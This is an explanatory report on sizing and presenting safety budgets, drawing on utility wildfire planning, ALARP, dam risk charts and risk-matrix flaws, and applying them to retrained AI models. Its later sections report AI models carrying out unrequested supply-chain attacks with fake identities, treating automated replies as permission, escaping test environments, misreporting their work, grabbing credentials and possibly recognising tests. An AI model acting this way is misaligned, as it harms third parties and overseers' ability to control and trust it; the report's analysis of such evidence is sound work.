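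AI safety is a young field, so this exception could apply to it, which would change the division a lot. With square-root returns, each line's funding should be proportional to the square of its productivity. If one line achieved three times as much as another from the same spending, it should receive nine times as much money, or $36 million of the $40 million. The team would then need to be fairly confident about which line was better, since a mistake would put 90% of the budget into the less productive one.

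Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that returns do not diminish steeply when the danger is a permanent catastrophe. They measure safety in "nines": 99% reliability is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine makes the catastrophe ten times less likely and the average time before it ten times longer. Cutting a yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% extends that time from 100 years to 1,000, and the next nine extends it to 10,000.

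However, the first of those steps removes 0.9 percentage points of annual risk and the second only 0.09, so the first reduces one year's expected loss by ten times as much. The argument for nines is reasonable if the loss is permanent and the same risk returns every year. It doesn't apply to a $10 billion accident from which everyone recovers, and it leaves out what each nine costs. It is also weaker when other catastrophes are likely. If something else had a 1% chance of ending civilisation each year, cutting the AI risk from 0.1% to 0.01% would extend civilisation's average survival time from about 91 years to 99.

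Dividing a budget is also harder when safeguards share a weakness. Half of the earlier filters' misses, for example, came from the same rare language. Adding a second such filter roughly halves the risk, and so would training the first filter on that language. Doing both would cut the share of dangerous requests that get through from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 40,000.

The value of each project therefore depends on which others the team funds. A team that ranked the projects separately would see two equally good options and could easily spend its money on more filters. The team needs to compare combinations of projects and look especially for work on weaknesses that several safeguards share.

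### Several large catastrophes at once

Governments face a related problem when they consider measures costly enough to make a whole society poorer. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that preventing all of several catastrophes may be a mistake, even if preventing each one alone would be worth the cost.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at the later date. Society would give up as much as 40% to prevent either one, so preventing each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Welfare in each period is −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption and its normal level is 1, so a further loss of the same size reduces welfare more when people are poorer.

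| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | **−4.62** |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

It is best to prevent only one of the two catastrophes. Paying for that leaves society so much poorer that it would give up only 33% of what remains to prevent the other, which costs 35%.

The general rule in the paper is that "benefits add, costs multiply". Let *B* be the proportional gain in welfare from preventing a catastrophe and *K* the proportional loss from paying for it. Society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

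(1 + sum of the *B*s) ÷ (product of the (1 + *K*)s).

Taking the most valuable project first and then adding others can miss the best set. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, one catastrophe has *B* = 1 and *K* = 0.5, and two others each have *B* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.25. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, for a score of 1.33. Preventing all three gives a score of 1.37, but preventing only the second and third gives 1.41.

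The interdependence remains even if society can reduce a risk without eliminating it. The ordinary test works when the projects are few and small compared with the economy. It also works if a given percentage loss of consumption hurts rich and poor equally, but Martin and Pindyck think people are more averse to risk than that assumption implies. Their 2015 model counts only lost consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2021) extends the analysis to lost lives.

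A $60 million safety package is far too small for this to matter to society as a whole. It could matter for spending several percent of GDP on AI risk. Jones's model evaluates spending on that scale but leaves out what the same society might also pay to prevent pandemics or nuclear war. A small company could face the same problem if each of two safety programmes would take a third of its resources.

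## Presenting spending options with the risk that remains

The people who approve a safety budget rarely do the analysis behind it. A board that sees only each option's cost and benefit doesn't know how much risk it is accepting. For every option, it needs the cost, the risk before and after, the range around those figures, who would bear the remaining loss, and how much more the next more expensive option would cost and
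 how much more risk it would remove. For example, the hypothetical developer's $60 million package leaves $70 million of expected loss. To decide whether to stop there, the board needs to know that spending another $90 million would remove only $20 million of that loss.

### How California's utilities justify safety spending

Power lines can start wildfires, and utility customers pay to prevent them. In California, customers can also have to pay for the damage, even if the utility ran its lines prudently. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) therefore reviews the large energy utilities' spending plans on a four-year cycle. In 2022 the CPUC's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* replaced an abstract scoring formula with standard dollar values, so that utilities could compare risk reduction with cost.

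Under the CPUC's *Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2025), a utility estimates the yearly likelihood of each type of accident and the range of possible consequences for safety, power supply and money. It converts the consequences into dollars and multiplies their average by the likelihood. It does this separately for groups of equipment with similar risks, so that averaging doesn't hide dangerous stretches of line among safe ones. The CPUC's preferred method sorts equipment into fifths by likelihood and fifths by consequence, which gives 25 groups.

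The utility then repeats the calculation as if the proposed programme were in place, and counts the fall in risk as the programme's benefit. It ranks its programmes by *benefit-cost ratio*, which is the present value of the benefit divided by the present value of the cost. If two measures overlap, such as insulating a wire and trimming the trees around it, the utility has to evaluate them together because their combined benefit isn't the sum of their separate benefits. The utility also has to explain any difference between predicted and recorded losses.

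The dollar values strongly affect the ranking. *Prepared Direct Testimony of Jonathan T. Woldemariam* (2026), part of San Diego Gas & Electric's June filing, values a death at $17.5 million and a destroyed building at $1 million. A minute without power costs $37.64 for a business and 8 cents for a household. An eight-hour power cut therefore counts as about $18,000 for each business and $38 for each household, so a line that serves many businesses tends to rank higher than one that serves mostly homes.

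### One power line near San Diego

Woldemariam analyzes one section of power line in Ramona, a community in San Diego County. The section has about 19 miles of overhead wire and serves 305 customers. Its estimated risk is $15.04 million a year, the second highest in the utility's high-fire-threat area. Wildfire accounts for $13.34 million of this, and the rest comes from power cuts, some of them deliberate. Since 2017 the utility has switched the line off for 1,936 hours to avoid starting fires.

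The utility could cover the wires with insulation or bury them. The table gives present values over 55 years, in millions of dollars. The costs, savings, benefits and ratios come from the filing. The last column is a rough calculation based on the yearly risk and the filing's inflation and discount rates. It leaves out any growth in risk from climate change.

| Option | Upfront cost | Upkeep saved | Risk removed | Benefit-cost ratio | Risk left |
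|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a | About 325 |
| Cover the wires | 25 | 2.5 | 126 | 5.64 | About 200 |
| Bury the wires | 50 | 14 | 319 | 8.74 | About 6 |

Both options easily pass a test of whether benefits exceed costs, but they differ in how much risk they leave. Covering the wires would leave well over half of the risk in place. After savings on upkeep, burying the wires costs about $14 million more than covering them and removes another $193 million of risk, or about $14 of risk for each extra dollar spent.

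The utility tested its choices for each line under 1,008 combinations of assumptions about the cost of both options, the effectiveness of covered wires, the effect of climate change, growth in housing and population, and how much extra weight to give severe fires. The model recommends an option only if it comes out ahead in more than half of the runs that give severe fires extra weight and in more than half of those that don't. If neither option does, engineers assess the line further. They can also override a recommendation if the option would be hard to build.

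All 1,008 runs assumed that burying wires is 98% effective and used the same value for a death and the same discount rate, so their agreement is no evidence that the choice would hold if any of these changed. The full proposal, 400 miles of buried line and 200 miles of covered line, would cost about $1.2 billion at the filing's prices per mile.

### Why the highest ratio can be the wrong choice

When both ratios are positive, Woldemariam's method selects the option with the higher ratio. This works for the line in Ramona at the expected prices, but it can fail when the options are alternatives for the same site.

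Suppose covered wire cost $810,000 a mile, the lowest price the utility tested, instead of $1.31 million. Covering the line would cost about $13 million after savings, and its ratio would rise to about 9.7, above the 8.74 for burying it, so the method would favor covered wire. But burying the line would still remove $193 million more risk for about $23 million more, or over $8 of risk for each extra dollar. Unless the utility could remove more risk by spending the $23 million elsewhere, it should still bury the line.

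The invented developer would make the same mistake if it ranked its packages by ratio. At a 2% failure probability, the $20 million package removes $4 of expected loss per dollar and the $60 million package removes about $2.17. But the extra $40 million for the larger package is worth spending, because it removes another $50 million of expected loss. Ratios are useful for ranking separate projects that compete for a fixed budget, but when the packages are alternatives, the board needs the added cost and benefit of moving from each package to the next larger one.

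California's regulator also requires only a narrow range of budgets. Utilities must show what they would buy with 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of the amount they request. They may add other budgets, but they don't have to show what more money would achieve. If the invented developer asked for $60 million under these rules, it would have to show its board plans for $51 million, $54 million, $57 million and $60 million, but not the $20 million or $150 million packages.

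CPUC staff have also had trouble tracing how the utility turns its rankings into decisions. The CPUC's *Evaluation Report on Sempra's 2025 RAMP* (2025) found a "material transparency gap" in an earlier filing, in which the utility calculated ratios for groups of equipment, as required, but chose projects line by line. The staff asked the utility to show how each chosen project related to its group. They did not check whether the cost projections were reasonable, so any error in them would carry through to the ratios.

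California's method has no general limit on how much risk may remain. Energy Central's *New rulemakings at the CPUC* reports that the commission has opened a proceeding to consider a formal standard for tolerable risk. The commission already applies stricter tests to one programme for burying power lines. Projects in that programme need a ratio of at least 1 and must meet set risk thresholds, and the utility can recover its costs only if the projects outperform the alternatives (Energy Central, 2025).

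### British networks and American dams

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, uses risk estimates in pounds to hold network companies to the results it has funded them to deliver. Its *Consultation on issuing updates to Network Asset Risk Metric Handbook* (2025) explains that the metric is meant to measure what consumers gain when a company replaces or refurbishes equipment. Each company forecasts the risk on its network with and without the planned work, and the difference is the benefit.

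Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Final Determinations NARM Annex (REVISED)* (2021) makes that benefit a target by setting the risk reduction that gas and electricity companies must deliver, along with the money allowed for it. Ofgem adjusts the funding afterwards and can also penalise a company that delivers too little.

A company can meet such a target while its network becomes more dangerous. Suppose a network's risk is £100 million a year and would rise to £130 million as equipment ages. If the company promises to remove £25 million of risk and does so, the remaining risk is £105 million, higher than at the start. According to National Grid, targets under the previous price controls reflected the risk remaining on the network. The current targets measure the benefit of the work instead. This holds companies responsible for what they do and not for how fast their equipment ages, but anyone deciding whether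 the network is safe enough still needs to know how much risk remains.

US dam agencies plot deaths on a chart instead of converting them into money. The *f-N charts* in guidance from FERC (2020), the federal regulator of non-federal hydroelectric dams, show the yearly probability of failure against the number of people who would die. Both scales normally rise in multiples of ten. A dam with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a failure that kills one person has the same expected loss of life as one with a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of a failure that kills 1,000. The two dams appear far apart on the chart, so an agency can choose to treat the second more strictly. The Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many large dams in the western states, uses both the yearly failure probability and the expected loss of life per year.

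An *F-N curve*, with a capital F, instead gives the yearly chance of at least N deaths. Suppose a dam could fail in two ways. One has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and would kill 10 people, while the other has a 1 in 100,000 chance and would kill 200. The curve is at 11 in 100,000 for any N up to 10, then drops to 1 in 100,000 for any N from 11 to 200. A repair that makes failure less likely lowers the curve, and a better warning system moves it left because fewer people would die.

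FERC's examples include charts that show the uncertainty in each point and others that break the risk down by water level. An owner could use the water-level charts to see how much it would reduce the risk by keeping the reservoir lower until it can afford a repair. None of these charts shows what an option costs, so the owner has to present the cost alongside them.

Agencies also need a line on the chart to separate tolerable risks from intolerable ones. Lundqvist (2022) notes that existing guidelines used historical data as a benchmark and builds a new F-N curve from US dam failures. An owner can use such a curve to check whether a dam is more dangerous than dams have been in the past, but not to determine whether people should accept the historical rate.

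### ALARP and gross disproportion

British workplace safety law goes further than these methods. It requires operators to choose the safest option unless it costs far too much for what it achieves, a duty known as keeping risk *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three zones. In the unacceptable zone, the operator must reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever the cost. In the broadly acceptable zone, the risk is so low that HSE does not usually ask for more. In the tolerable zone between them, the operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far too much for what it achieves.

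HSE's 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the upper boundary at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both.

The test for "too much" comes from a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. The owner may refuse only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so they must still take a measure that costs slightly more than it is worth.

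In practice the operator divides the cost of a measure by its benefit and compares the result with a *disproportion factor*. No court has set one, but HSE describes rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant. They allow costs of up to 3 times the benefit for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high ones. For major industrial hazards, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* uses a factor of at least 1 or 2 near the broadly acceptable zone and at least 10 at the edge of the unacceptable one. Slides from a meeting of UKOPA (2006), the association of British pipeline operators, describe the factor as rarely above about 30.

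HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives a worked example, using values from 2003. A chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. At £1,336,800 per death and smaller sums for the injuries, one explosion would do about £37 million of harm. Over the plant's 25-year life, the expected harm is about £9,300. HSE thinks the operator is unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times that amount, so the operator might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

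ALARP can require much more spending than the marginal rule. HSE tells operators to compare each option with the present situation and choose the one that leaves the least risk, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. Suppose the invented developer's whole $10 billion loss counted as harm to people. At a 2% failure probability, the $150 million package removes $150 million of expected loss, so its cost equals its benefit. The developer would have to buy it, although the marginal rule limits spending to $60 million. Even if the developer considered only the step from $60 million to $150 million, it would be paying $90 million to remove $20 million of expected loss, a ratio of 4.5, which is still within a factor of 10.

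HSE does not consider whether a company can afford a measure, so the test would be the same for a small AI developer and a rich one. ORR, Britain's rail regulator, expects operators to compare cost with risk reduction for each piece of equipment separately. If a £5,000 device is worth fitting to one machine, a company with 1,000 equally dangerous machines has to fit all of them, whatever the total cost.

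### A judgement that looks like a calculation

The result depends largely on the disproportion factor, which somebody has to choose. Suppose a measure to eliminate the explosion risk at the chemical plant costs £50,000. With the same estimates of risk and cost, the operator must pay for it if the factor is 10 but can refuse if the factor is 3, because the limit is then about £28,000. A board told only that the measure "fails the cost-benefit test" may not realise that the result depends on the factor.

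HSE accepts that the factor is a judgement. It has no formula and expects operators to justify the figure they use, if possible by comparison with similar cases. It also won't accept a cost-benefit analysis as a complete ALARP argument or as a reason to ignore established good practice. In most cases inspectors compare what the operator does with good practice and need no calculation. HSE defends the bias towards safety partly because the estimates are imprecise and underestimating a large risk can lead to many deaths.

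This reply is reasonable for an inspector who can question the operator, but it helps a board less, since the board may see only the final figure. An analyst can help by listing the cost, the unmultiplied benefit and the factor separately. HSE also asks operators, in its checklist, to consider how wrong their inputs could be. If the estimates could be out by a factor of 3, a £200,000 measure at the chemical plant would not be clearly excessive, because it is only about twice the £93,000 limit.

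The choice of discount rate is another judgement that is easy to miss. Under HSE's checklist, operators should discount future safety benefits by no more than 1.5% a year, so a benefit 30 years away keeps at least 64% of its value. In its main calculations, San Diego Gas & Electric discounts such a benefit by about 4% a year after inflation, which leaves 30%. The CPUC requires utilities to report results at three discount rates, so readers can at least see the difference.

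### Tables, curves and matrices

An *options table* has one row for each budget and can include everything the board needs, but it becomes hard to read with many options. A *cost–risk curve* plots spending against remaining risk and shows where extra money starts to achieve little. For the invented developer, the curve would fall steeply until spending reaches $20 million, less steeply until $60 million, and then flatten. A smooth line through these points would wrongly suggest that the developer could choose a $40 million package, which nobody has offered.

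Both displays usually show expected loss, which can hide how large a single loss could be. The $60 million package leaves a 0.7% chance of a $10 billion accident, so the expected loss is $70 million. Another package might leave the chance at 2% but limit the damage to $3.5 billion, which also gives $70 million. A company worth $5 billion would survive a $3.5 billion loss but not a $10 billion one. A *loss-exceedance curve* shows the yearly chance of losing more than each amount, much as an F-N curve does for deaths. The chance of losing more than $3.5 billion would be 0.7% with the first package and zero with the second. The curve is less useful for choosing how much to spend, since it leaves out cost.

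A *risk matrix* is simpler than any of these. It sorts likelihood and severity into a few bands each, and each cell of the resulting grid has a colour or label that gives the rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such ratings can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

In one of Cox's examples, a risk matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at one half. It rates a risk low if both scores are below one half and medium if only one is above it. Among risks whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, the more severe ones are less likely. If both scores are between 0.25 and 0.5, the risk is rated low, and their product is at least 0.125. If one score is above 0.5, the other is below 0.25, and the risk is rated medium although the product is less than 0.125. Every medium risk of these is therefore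 smaller than every low one, so using the matrix to set priorities among them would be worse than choosing at random.

Moving the cuts or adding more bands doesn't remove the problem altogether. Cox showed that if a top-rated cell shares an edge with a bottom-rated one, some risks in the top-rated cell must be smaller than some in the bottom-rated cell. Risk rises along the shared edge but is almost equal just either side of it, so a top-rated risk near the low end is smaller than a bottom-rated risk near the high end. Designers can avoid this by putting a middle rating between the two, but large and small risks can still share a cell. Safety problems are especially prone to the reversal in Cox's example because the worst accidents tend to be the rarest.

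The range of options shown can also influence a choice. In an experiment that Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992, people offered two cameras at different prices split evenly between them. When a third, much more expensive camera was also offered, 57% chose the middle-priced one and only 22% chose the cheapest. A board may be harder to sway than a camera buyer, but an analyst could still make a $150 million package look moderate by listing a $300 million one above it. California's narrow range of budgets could have a similar effect, because the utility's own request never looks much larger than the alternatives.

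### An options table with ranges

The table below adds ranges to the estimates for the invented developer. The yearly failure probability is 2%, with a range of 0.2% to 20%. The small package leaves 50% to 70% of the risk, the middle one 25% to 45%, and the large one 15% to 35%. As in the earlier example, the developer could pay for only $1 billion of the $10 billion loss. Each cell gives the central estimate, with the range in brackets.

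| Budget ($ million) | Yearly chance of the accident | Remaining expected loss ($ million) | Part that falls on others ($ million) | Loss removed by each extra dollar in this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% (0.2–20%) | 200 (20–2,000) | 180 (18–1,800) | n/a |
| 20 | 1.2% (0.1–14%) | 120 (10–1,400) | 108 (9–1,260) | $4.00 ($0.40–$40) |
| 60 | 0.7% (0.05–9%) | 70 (5–900) | 63 (4.5–810) | $1.25 ($0.13–$12.50) |
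| 150 | 0.5% (0.03–7%) | 50 (3–700) | 45 (2.7–630) | $0.22 ($0.02–$2.20) |

The ranges in the last column reflect only uncertainty about the failure probability. Each package's performance is fixed at its central estimate, so including uncertainty about how well the packages work would widen the ranges.

The ranges of remaining losses for the two largest budgets, $5–900 million and $3–700 million, overlap mostly because both depend on the same unknown failure probability. Whatever that probability is, the larger package leaves less risk on the central estimates of performance. The last column shows the difference that matters for the decision. The final $90 million is worth spending only if the failure probability is near the top of its range, so a board that buys the large package is betting that the pessimistic estimates are roughly right.

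The fourth column matters to anyone outside the company because, with the middle package, the developer bears only $7 million of the remaining expected loss while others bear $63 million. A regulator might reasonably ask for the next package even if the developer's board would not.

### What a verbal rating leaves out

AI developers often describe risk in words, while a dam owner would give a number. Anthropic, for example, rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5. These ratings show an increase in risk only if they refer to the same harm over the same period and assume the same safeguards. A rating for the chance that a model acts against its developer's wishes can't be compared with one for the chance that criminals misuse it. Wider use could also raise the total risk even if each task were as safe as before.

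People also interpret such words very differently. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences in the UN climate panel's reports conveyed. The panel had defined terms such as "very unlikely" numerically, yet many answers fell outside its definitions, even when volunteers could consult them. Answers were closer to the definitions when the sentence itself included the numerical range.

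The word "low" is ambiguous enough to change a budget. It could fairly describe both a 0.2% and a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, yet the hypothetical developer's best budget is zero at 0.2% and $60 million at 2%.

A board also can't learn from a one-word rating what it would cost to get from "low" back to "very low", or whether any measure could do so. To make the rating useful for a spending decision, a developer would have to publish the harm and period the rating covers, a numerical range, and the cost and expected effect of the next safeguard it decided not to buy.

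## Why asset-management methods fit retrained AI models poorly

A board that approves a $60 million safety package because the failure probability is 2% assumes that the probability will stay close to 2% while the package is in use. Owners of pipes and transformers can usually make that assumption. They have data on many past failures, their equipment wears out slowly, most failures happen separately, repairs last for years, and the equipment does little harm before it enters service. AI developers can count on far fewer of these conditions, because each training run can change the model whose failure probability was estimated.

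### Failure records and wear

A water company owns thousands of kilometres of similar pipe. If 10,000 km of cast-iron main has 500 bursts in a year, the company can estimate the annual rate at 5 bursts per 100 km, and the count would typically vary by only 4% or 5% by chance. It can then apply that rate to any stretch of the same age and material, including one that has never burst.

An AI developer may run millions of copies of a model, but the copies are identical, so together they are a large sample of only one model's behaviour. They show how often that model makes common mistakes, but very little about how the next model will behave. To estimate the next model's risk, the developer has to count training runs. If it has released 12 models without a disaster, it has 12 observations, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on the chance of disaster per model at about 25%. Even that bound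 assumes the 12 models are as similar as lengths of pipe.

Pipes corrode and transformer insulation breaks down slowly, by about the same amount each year. Engineers can track a transformer's decay by measuring the gases dissolved in its oil. If its failure probability rises from 1% this year to 1.1% next year, a planner who still uses this year's inspection next year makes only a small mistake.

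An AI model doesn't wear out with use. Unless someone retrains it, its weights are the same after a billion conversations as they were at the start. Its risk can still change if users discover new ways around its filters or the developer connects it to more tools. Retraining can raise or lower the risk in one jump, and a planner can't predict the size of that jump from the model's age.

### Separate failures and lasting repairs

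An owner of 10,000 transformers, each with a 1% yearly chance of failing independently, should expect about 100 failures a year. In most years the count will be between 80 and 120, so the owner knows roughly how many spares to keep. Storms and heatwaves can make many units fail together, so planners have to allow for them separately.

Now suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a model with a shared fault, and there is a 1% chance each year that something triggers the fault in all of them. The average is again 100 failures a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there are no failures, and in the other year all 10,000 copies fail. A company that could cope with 120 failures in a year might not survive 10,000.

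An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, suggests how failures can cluster in one model. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI may not have run each model equally often, so these counts can't be compared as rates. Still, a planner who averaged all 122 runs would get a figure that described none of the models well.

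Repairs to ordinary equipment also last. The San Diego utility counted 55 years of benefits from burying a power line. But an AI developer may fix a fault in one model and find it again in the next. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the newer model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

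How long a repair lasts can determine whether it is worth buying. The hypothetical developer's $60 million package lowers the yearly failure probability from 2% to 0.7%, which removes $130 million of expected loss if the effect lasts all year. If the developer replaces its model every three months and the package works only on the first model, it removes $32.5 million, little more than half its cost. If each new model retains half of the previous model's benefit, the package removes about $61 million over the year and barely pays for itself.

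### Harm before release

An electrical transformer that fails a factory test may damage the test bay, but no customer loses power. Owners can therefore count most of the risk from the day the equipment enters service.

An AI agent can do damage while its developer is training or testing it. In July 2026, autonomous agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). On 20 September, a research model in training used a gap in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. A safety budget that started at release would not have paid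 for protection against either event.

Testing can therefore add to the risk it is meant to measure. A study that settled the experts' dispute about the failure probability was worth about $52 million to the invented developer. If running the study had a 0.5% chance of causing the $10 billion accident, it would add $50 million of expected loss and cancel nearly all of that value. The developer could lower the chance by cutting the test environment off from the internet, but isolation may make the test easier for a model to recognise. OpenAI has accepted that trade-off for training, saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access.

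### How risk changed between two OpenAI models

AISI found a large increase in one dangerous behaviour between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It gave the models simulated cybersecurity challenges and checked whether they carried out *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people will install. No one had asked the models to do this, and the targets were outside the scope of the test. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

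In attacks that took several steps, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts that disputed accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed an attack.

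AISI measured these percentages in a simulation, using a pre-release version without the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so they don't estimate how often the released model attacks anyone. AISI says the main limitation is that the models may have recognised the simulation. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's paper, adds that some runs used up their budget in the early stages of an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. Analysts defined the stages after reading the transcripts, and GPT-5.5's result comes from fewer runs.

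To estimate an attack rate for ordinary use from these figures, a developer would need to know how often real tasks put the model in a similar position. If 1 in 100,000 of the invented developer's 100 million yearly tasks did so, a model without safeguards would complete 63 attacks a year at Sol's rate and 292 at Astra's. If only 1 in 10 million did, the totals would be about 0.6 and 2.9. AISI's test does not show which frequency is closer to the real one.

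Other tests of the same two models found changes of very different sizes, and one found an improvement.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a completed unrequested attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Average success on long hacking scenarios (Irregular) | 27% | 59% |
| Average success on network attack tasks (Irregular) | 94% | 100% |
| Average success at evading detection (Irregular) | About the same as Astra | 52% |
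| Serious flags for misbehaviour in simulated tasks (OpenAI) | 73 | 34 |

The middle three rows come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports the OpenAI figures in the last row, which cover 54,218 tasks. OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra less than half as often as Sol overall, but more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages.

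A single risk score would hide these opposite movements, and the choice of test could change the budget. Suppose the invented developer had a 2% failure probability with a model like Sol. Scaling that figure by AISI's attack rates would give about 9.3% for a model like Astra, just high enough to make the $150 million package the best choice. Scaling it by OpenAI's flags would give about 0.9%, making the $20 million package the best choice. Neither scaling is sound, because an accident could come from behaviour that one of the tests doesn't cover. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of misbehaviour leads to the accident it fears before it can use either trend.

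Even specialists can misjudge how fast these changes come. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts.

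Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no human defenders, the models ran without safeguards, and a router error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but still advised organisations to consider any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier out of date. Asset managers, by contrast, could still use a pipe inspection from 2025.

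### What old evidence says about a new model

Retraining weakens old evidence even if the developer expects the new model to be just as safe. Suppose the old model fails 1 time in 10,000, and the developer knows this from long use. It is 95% sure that the new model has the same failure rate, but there is a 5% chance that training introduced a fault that makes it fail 1 time in 100. The average failure probability is then

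0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595,

or about 6 in 10,000. The small doubt has made the average six times higher, and the 5% case accounts for 84% of it. More experience with the old model would barely help. Even if the developer somehow proved that the old model never failed, the average for the new one would still be 5 in 10,000.

New tests help much more. After 300 trials of the new model without a failure, the chance that it has the fault falls from 5% to about 0.3%, and the average failure probability falls to about 1.3 in 10,000. This takes only 300 trials because a model that fails 1 time in 100 would usually fail at least once in that many. If the fault showed up only once in 100,000 uses but did far more damage each time, 300 trials would reveal almost nothing about whether the model had it. The calculation assumes that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

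Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao studied replacements of this kind in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced* (2020). They found that an assessor can be too optimistic about the new software after starting from the same beliefs as for the old version and updating them with new tests. This can happen even if the assessor is certain that the new software is at least as reliable as the old, which makes the approach seem cautious.

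In an invented example, an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a program never fails and a 50% chance that it has a fault that makes it fail 1 time in 100. Engineers replace it with a version in which the fault, if present, causes a failure only 1 time in 1,000, and the new version passes 500 tests. If the assessor still assumed a failure rate of 1 in 100 for the fault, they would conclude that the tests would almost certainly have revealed it, and would estimate the average failure probability at about 1 in 15,000. But the rarer fault has a 61% chance of going unnoticed in 500 tests, so the correct average is about 1 in 2,600, nearly six times higher.

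An AI developer can easily read too much into clean tests. If training makes a harmful behaviour rarer without removing it, the model is safer, but the same number of clean tests is weaker evidence that the behaviour is gone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as updated on 9 September, notes in its change log that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

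### Limits on the change in risk

Nuclear regulators assess each modification to a changing system. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers proposed changes to the conditions under which the commission licensed a plant. The owner recalculates the yearly probability of serious damage to the reactor core with the change in place. The commission will normally consider an increase of less than 1 in a million. It will consider an increase of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 only if the plant's total risk is below about 1 in 10,000, and it does not normally allow a larger increase. The owner must also preserve backup defences and safety margins, and monitor the effect of the change.

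This method depends on an up-to-date risk model of the whole plant, which takes specialist staff to maintain. An engineer who replaces a pump can find the pump in the fault tree, change its failure rate and recalculate. An AI developer can't do the same after retraining a model, because training changes parameters throughout the model and nobody can say in advance which branches of a fault tree it will affect.

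A developer could still borrow the idea of limiting the change by running the same tests on the old and new models. Unrealistic test conditions can still give an informative comparison if they distort both results in the same way. But if the new model is better at recognising tests, it may look safer than it is.

The comparison costs more when the behaviour is rare. With the usual statistical standards, a tester needs about 45 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.3% to 29.2%. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 runs of each model. At $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, testing the new model alone would cost about $40 million, or two thirds of the invented developer's preferred safety budget.

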